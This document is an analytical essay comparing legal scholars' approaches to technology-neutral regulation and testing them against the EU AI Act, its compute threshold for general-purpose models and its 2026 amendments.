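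In Bennett Moses's 2007 wording, an invention was relevant because of what it made possible. The word "performed" in the later wording also covers what people do with the invention and the arrangements they build around it. Railways made fast travel over land possible, but Leenes, drawing on Braden Allenby's history, describes how they also came to depend on standard time and the telegraph. At one point Buffalo had three different local times and Pittsburgh had six. A lawyer who studied only the locomotive would have missed these arrangements. The new wording also brings Bennett Moses closer to Reed, whose "business models" were patterns of use. Kaminski (2023), in *Technological "Disruption" of the Law's Imagined Scene*, similarly argues that it is the social use of technology that upsets a law's assumptions.

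The 2016 chapter also discusses what justifies regulation. On Leenes's reading, harm, risk or some other public concern justifies it, and technology's presence alone never does. Violence and viruses call for a response even when no technology is involved, and some technologies, such as vaccines, reduce harm. Technology is still important because it keeps changing and makes new conduct possible. Society must then decide whether to permit, enable, encourage, discourage or prohibit that conduct, a wider range of options than step 2 of the checklist offered.

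Bennett Moses's approach does not rule out technology-specific rules. The UNSW Allens Hub (2023), the research centre that she directs, points out that lawmakers banned particular human cloning techniques because the techniques themselves raised ethical concerns, so the law had to define them. A definition of AI, by contrast, is useful only if it matches the problem lawmakers want to solve, and some problems that people associate with AI, such as fake photographs, are much older. In a 2025 interview on the podcast Technology and Security, Bennett Moses said that governments were doing "not terribly well" at this. She gave the EU's AI Act as an example of starting with a technology and then working out what law it needs.

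### Leenes's objection

Leenes, a colleague of Koops at Tilburg, has built a textbook around sociotechnical change. He quotes Bennett Moses at length and adopts her way of posing the question. But in his preface he criticises general advice that her approach shares, without naming her. He writes that it is easy to say regulators should look at the context of use, but that this "does not clarify what we need to look at, or why". For example, a self-driving car's colour and number of wheels are irrelevant to a regulator, while its lack of a traditional driver may be important, and the advice does not explain the difference.

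Bennett Moses's checklist partly explains why a vehicle's missing driver matters and its colour does not. Step 4 is to look for rules that worked only because something did not yet exist. Leenes mentions Article 8 of the Vienna Convention on road traffic, which appears to require a human driver but does not depend on the vehicle's colour. Bennett Moses's collision standard for brakes gives the same result.

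This works less well if no existing rule relies on the feature in question. Step 2 then leaves the decision to the values of whoever is using the checklist, and it would not have helped a lawyer looking at the first locomotives to foresee the need for standard time. Leenes suggests also asking what the technology is for, who is supposed to use it, who is promoting it and how they expect to make money. He concedes that these questions do not fully solve the problem, because which features seem relevant depends partly on the issues a regulator already has in mind. A regulator would probably have to revise the description of the technology as new problems emerged.

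The checklist lacks Leenes's questions about money and interests. Companies typically complain that the rules are unclear or too restrictive, or in Bennett Moses's terms, uncertain or over-inclusive. Such complaints may be justified, but Leenes observes that when new services like Uber ask for regulation, they want it on terms that suit them. Labels can also mislead, since someone who thinks of a business only as "e-commerce" may not notice that older rules on distance selling already cover it. A regulator who fills in step 1 with a company's own description of its product may wrongly conclude from the remaining steps that there is a gap in the law.

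## Maas, AI law and the test of fast-changing capabilities

Leenes complained that advice to study a technology's context does not tell regulators which features matter. Maas partly answers this complaint for AI. His doctoral thesis, *Artificial Intelligence Governance under Change*, examines how to govern a changing technology through institutions that it may also change. He then turned to regulation in a chapter, *Aligning AI Regulation to Sociotechnical Change* (2021), and expanded the argument in a book, *Architectures of Global AI Governance* (2025).

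The chapter describes two common approaches to AI policy. Some policymakers deal with one AI application at a time, while others start from an existing field of law and ask how AI affects its doctrines. Maas thinks both approaches are important but too isolated from each other. He wants policymakers to also ask how, when and why AI applications bring about sociotechnical change.

### Four levels and six kinds of problem

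*A Review of Matthijs M. Maas' Book, Architectures of Global AI Governance* (Rayón-Viña, 2026) explains that Maas divides AI into four levels. Techniques are the algorithms and methods that produce capabilities. Capabilities are functions that can supplement or replace human performance. Applications are the uses people make of these capabilities, and they have sociotechnical impacts on behaviour, social relations and power. For example, training a neural network on photographs is a technique, recognising faces is a capability, and searching a crowd for a suspect is an application. If people then stay away from demonstrations, that is an impact.

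Maas's test for new regulation depends on the last level. Legislation has to respond to a change in how people live or deal with one another, and to a problem that this change creates, so a new algorithm is not in itself a reason to legislate. A new law may be unnecessary when a bank upgrades its credit-scoring software, but necessary if the police start using an old technique on everybody.

A regulator who finds such a problem then has to identify its problem logic, Maas's term for a recurring type of AI governance problem that calls for its own kind of response. He distinguishes six:

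| Problem logic | Illustration |
|---|---|
| Ethical challenges | A biased scoring tool denies people public permits |
| Security threats | Criminals use a model to break into computer networks |
| Physical safety risks | An AI component that should stop a machine fails and injures a worker |
| Structural changes | Governments come to depend on a few companies for computing power |
| Common benefits | States share AI tools for monitoring an environmental treaty |
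| Disruption of governance | Courts can no longer rely on video evidence because fakes are so easy to make |

The permit office needs audits and a right of appeal, but these would do little against the criminals. The treaty tools need funding and cooperation, and a regulator who thinks only about risks may overlook them. Sorting these problems is harder for a general-purpose model, because a single product can raise several at once.

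In *Infrequently asked questions about my new book 'Architectures of Global AI Governance'*, Maas lists both the strengths and the drawbacks of technology neutrality among the book's subjects. He also jokes that "technology" is the most misused word in technology law. According to Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, Maas doubts that banning AI techniques would work, because the techniques have both harmless and harmful uses or do not match any identifiable harm. He would focus on capabilities instead. A rule about capabilities need not name a technique, so his approach is in practice close to technology-neutral drafting.

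Rayón-Viña admires the framework but doubts many governments could use it. It requires analysis and coordination across sectors, and many public bodies lack specialised staff. Maas hopes networks of recognised experts will help, but she says he does not explain in detail who would build, fund or oversee this capacity. She also asks why people who profit from opacity or rapid change would accept restraints.

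Chesterman develops the point about power. He thinks Maas barely deals with the fact that a few private companies decide what frontier AI to build and when to release it. He also notes that Maas declines to discuss which values or goals AI regimes should pursue, because these may change. This leaves a gap in the test, since a regulator can use the levels to describe a change but needs a goal to decide whether the law should resist it. Bennett Moses's checklist has the same gap in its question about what to ban or restrict.

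### The AI Act and general-purpose models

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Ojanen (2025) reports in *Technology Neutrality as a Way to Future-Proof Regulation* that the Commission wanted a definition of AI that was "as technology neutral and future proof as possible". Yet the proposal defined AI partly through an annex of techniques, such as machine learning and statistical methods, which the Commission could update. The final Act has no such list. It covers machine-based systems that operate with some autonomy and infer how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions.

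The EU AI Act mostly regulates uses. It prohibits a few, such as social scoring, and imposes heavy duties on high-risk systems in areas like education and law enforcement. It places few or no obligations on most other systems. This works well when a product has a clear purpose. For example, a company that sells exam-grading software can look up its duties.

A large language model can grade exams, write computer code or draft a legal letter, even if its developer had none of these uses in mind. The Commission had not provided for such models. The Act was still under negotiation when ChatGPT made them popular in late 2022, and legislators added separate rules for general-purpose models. Providers generally have to supply technical documentation and a summary of the training data, and follow EU copyright law.

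The Act sets a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which stricter duties apply. Under Article 51(2), the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider must then evaluate the model, test it against deliberate misuse, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft and attack.

France, Germany and Italy initially opposed the two tiers, arguing that the Act regulated "the application of AI and not the technology as such". Industry groups made the same objection. These critics were right that the threshold singles out one class of technology. But if legislators had followed their advice, the Act would have been under-inclusive, because it would have had no duties designed for models without a fixed purpose.

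Another critic, the Center for Data Innovation, used neutrality to argue for a narrower Act that covered only machine learning systems people cannot interpret. Ojanen replies that this is a request for a technology-specific rule. Both sides could appeal to neutrality because the Act treats AI differently from other software, but its definition of AI treats one AI technique much like another.

### How a compute threshold goes out of date

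Legislators chose computation because it is easier to measure than danger, but such a measure can become outdated, as it did in American export controls. According to *The governance misspecification problem*, in 1991 the United States defined a supercomputer as a machine capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. The government wanted to keep powerful machines from countries that might use them to design missiles or nuclear weapons. Ordinary computers soon passed the limit, and by the end of 2000 officials had raised it six times, to 85 billion. By then, buyers could outperform most supercomputers by linking many cheaper computers together, but the government did not replace the measure until 2006.

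A compute threshold for AI can become over-inclusive as computing gets cheaper, because more developers can afford to cross it, including some whose models are no longer unusual or dangerous. It can also become under-inclusive as developers learn to get more from the same amount of computation, because a capable model can then stay below it. Between 2017 and 2021, the cost of training a basic image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test fell from $1,000 to $5.

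The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a measure it adopts under powers granted in the original law. This is the kind of quick repair that Bennett Moses wanted from agencies. But changing the number cannot correct both errors, because raising the threshold would miss more of the efficient models and lowering it would catch more ordinary ones. The Commission's power to add other criteria for systemic risk is therefore more important. Ojanen cites DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that needed relatively little computation, as a reason for this power.

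Those criteria could include test results, but tests also become outdated. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI. The best score rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026, according to QbitAI (2026) in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* If a legislator had set a threshold of 50% in July 2025, no model would have met it, and 14 months later the test could hardly have distinguished between leading models. A rule about capabilities avoids naming a technique, but someone has to keep replacing the tests.

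### Did neutrality make the Act future-proof?

Ojanen examined nine policy documents that mentioned technology neutrality or future-proofing, including the Act, the Commission's draft and statements from governments, industry and civil society. Ojanen compared how these groups used the terms, then assessed the Act's scope, ability to anticipate risks and enforcement arrangements. Industry groups mainly wanted neutrality to leave room for new products, while civil society groups wanted the Act itself to last and keep protecting people's rights.

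Ojanen finds that the broad definition of AI helped, but so did the technology-specific rules for general-purpose models, without which the Act would have been "severely outdated". Ojanen is more critical of how the Act anticipates risks. The Act leaves much technical detail to private standards bodies, where industry has a strong influence, and it requires providers of high-risk systems to deal with "reasonably foreseeable" risks. Harms that nobody foresaw may come to light only once the system is in use.

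The Commission can quickly update parts of the Act on its own, but those updates don't get a full debate in parliament. Ojanen recommends combining technology-neutral and technology-specific provisions under democratic oversight. Ojanen also suggests that sunset clauses, which make a law expire unless legislators renew it, could force legislators to reconsider the law.

The study provides good evidence of how people argued over neutrality, but weaker evidence about durability, since most of the Act's duties had not yet taken effect. Ojanen also judges provisions largely by whether they widen the Act's scope, but a very wide scope can make a law over-inclusive, so that it no longer works as intended.

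The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, provides some evidence on both points. Legislators narrowed the definition of a "safety component" because the old one risked making too many systems high-risk. They also had to postpone the deadlines for the high-risk duties to 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The amendment cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities and assessment procedures. The general requirements had been in the statute since 2024, but companies lacked the standards explaining how to comply.

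The amendment also banned AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, often called "nudification" apps, and systems that produce child sexual abuse material. These new prohibitions needed a vote of the Parliament and the Council. The Commission can add high-risk uses to the Act's list on its own, but only within the areas already there, and it cannot add prohibitions. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) gives 2 December 2026 as the date from which the bans apply.

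The new bans name AI but no particular model or method. A company may not put a system on the market if it is intended to make such material. The same applies if users can foreseeably and repeatedly make the material without significant technical changes, and the company has not taken reasonable and adequate precautions. The amendment's preamble gives examples of precautions, such as filtering outputs and training a model to refuse, and ties adequacy to the state of the art. Companies therefore have to improve their safeguards as methods improve, though they may be unsure whether they have done enough.

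### What the four approaches would have advised in 2021

The following advice is inferred, with hindsight, from the methods of Koops, Reed, Bennett Moses and Maas. None of them is known to have given any of it to the Commission.

Koops's criteria would have supported an abstract statute, because AI was changing quickly, with regular reviews and with detailed standards beneath it to give companies legal certainty. The Commission's proposal was close to this. But a drafter could meet the criteria by removing every reference to a technique and still assume that each system has one intended purpose. Koops's solution also depends on the detailed standards being ready in time, and they were not.

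Reed would have been more likely to find that assumption, because his method starts by writing down the expected pattern of use. In 2021, the expected pattern was that a provider would build a system for a particular purpose and a customer would use it for that purpose. But in 2020 OpenAI had already released GPT-3, a language model that customers could adapt to many tasks. Reed's advice to regulate behaviour might then have led the Commission to impose duties on whoever could test and change the model. However, he also preferred to wait until patterns of use settled, and regulators have little sign of when that will happen with AI. His method also doesn't help them decide which models need the most testing.

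Bennett Moses's checklist begins with new conduct, so it would probably have produced less law about "AI" and more amendments to particular statutes. It had a good chance of exposing the problem of fake intimate images, because legal scholars were writing about deepfakes by 2019 and a lawyer could have asked whether existing offences covered both the person who made an image and the company that supplied the software. But nobody could have completed a list of the new conduct that general-purpose models would make possible, because, as Ojanen notes, larger models can develop abilities that their developers neither programmed nor predicted. A list written in 2021 would have needed constant revision.

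Anyone applying Maas's levels would have objected immediately to the annex of techniques. They would also have used the problem logics to distinguish unfair exam grading, where the school's use of the system is central, from a model that helps criminals attack computer networks. In the second case, it makes sense to impose duties on the developer before release. Maas's approach therefore comes closest to justifying the rules that legislators later added. But it does not supply a reliable measure of capability, which is why lawmakers used computation instead. It would also have given the Commission little warning that three large member states would oppose those rules.

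### Two dissenting views

Gregory Dickinson thinks the Commission's whole project was a mistake. In *Law Proofing the Future*, he argues that judges can adapt the general law of contract, tort and crime to AI case by case, as they did for earlier inventions. He says legislators cannot gather the scattered and changing information they would need to write good rules for a new technology. In his view, well-organised companies also influence the rules that legislators do write, and complicated procedures make those rules hard to update. His examples include a Mississippi law requiring social media platforms to check users' ages. Bluesky, a small competitor of the large platforms, stopped operating in the state.

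The AI Act's history partly supports him. Legislators wrote duties before the standards existed, missed general-purpose models in the first draft and later had to narrow a definition. Chesterman wants firm limits on uncontrollable AI, but he also thinks existing human rights and product liability law can deal with bias and ordinary safety problems.

Dickinson's argument is weaker where someone needs to act before harm occurs. Courts usually wait for an injured person to sue, and a lawsuit can take longer than the 14 months in which FrontierMath Tier 4 went from nearly unsolved to nearly solved. The ban on nudification apps shows another limit. The EU's legislators acknowledged that the conduct might already violate criminal law, but punishing a person who makes an image does not require the company behind the app to install safeguards, as the new ban does. The ban also responded to widespread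 use, so it did not depend on a forecast.

Currie and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking technology regulation in the age of AI risks*, take the opposite view, arguing that AI needs technology-specific governance because it is opaque, acts autonomously and creates systemic risks. They compare the EU's precautionary approach with American market oversight, Britain's flexible mixture and China's state control, and call for rules that are adaptive, proportionate and harmonised between countries.

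Their case is strongest for general-purpose models, where the EU could not rely on rules about particular uses. It is less convincing for AI as a whole, since some AI systems are simple enough for people to inspect. A legislator concerned about opacity could apply a rule to every system whose decisions people cannot explain, whether or not anyone calls the system AI.
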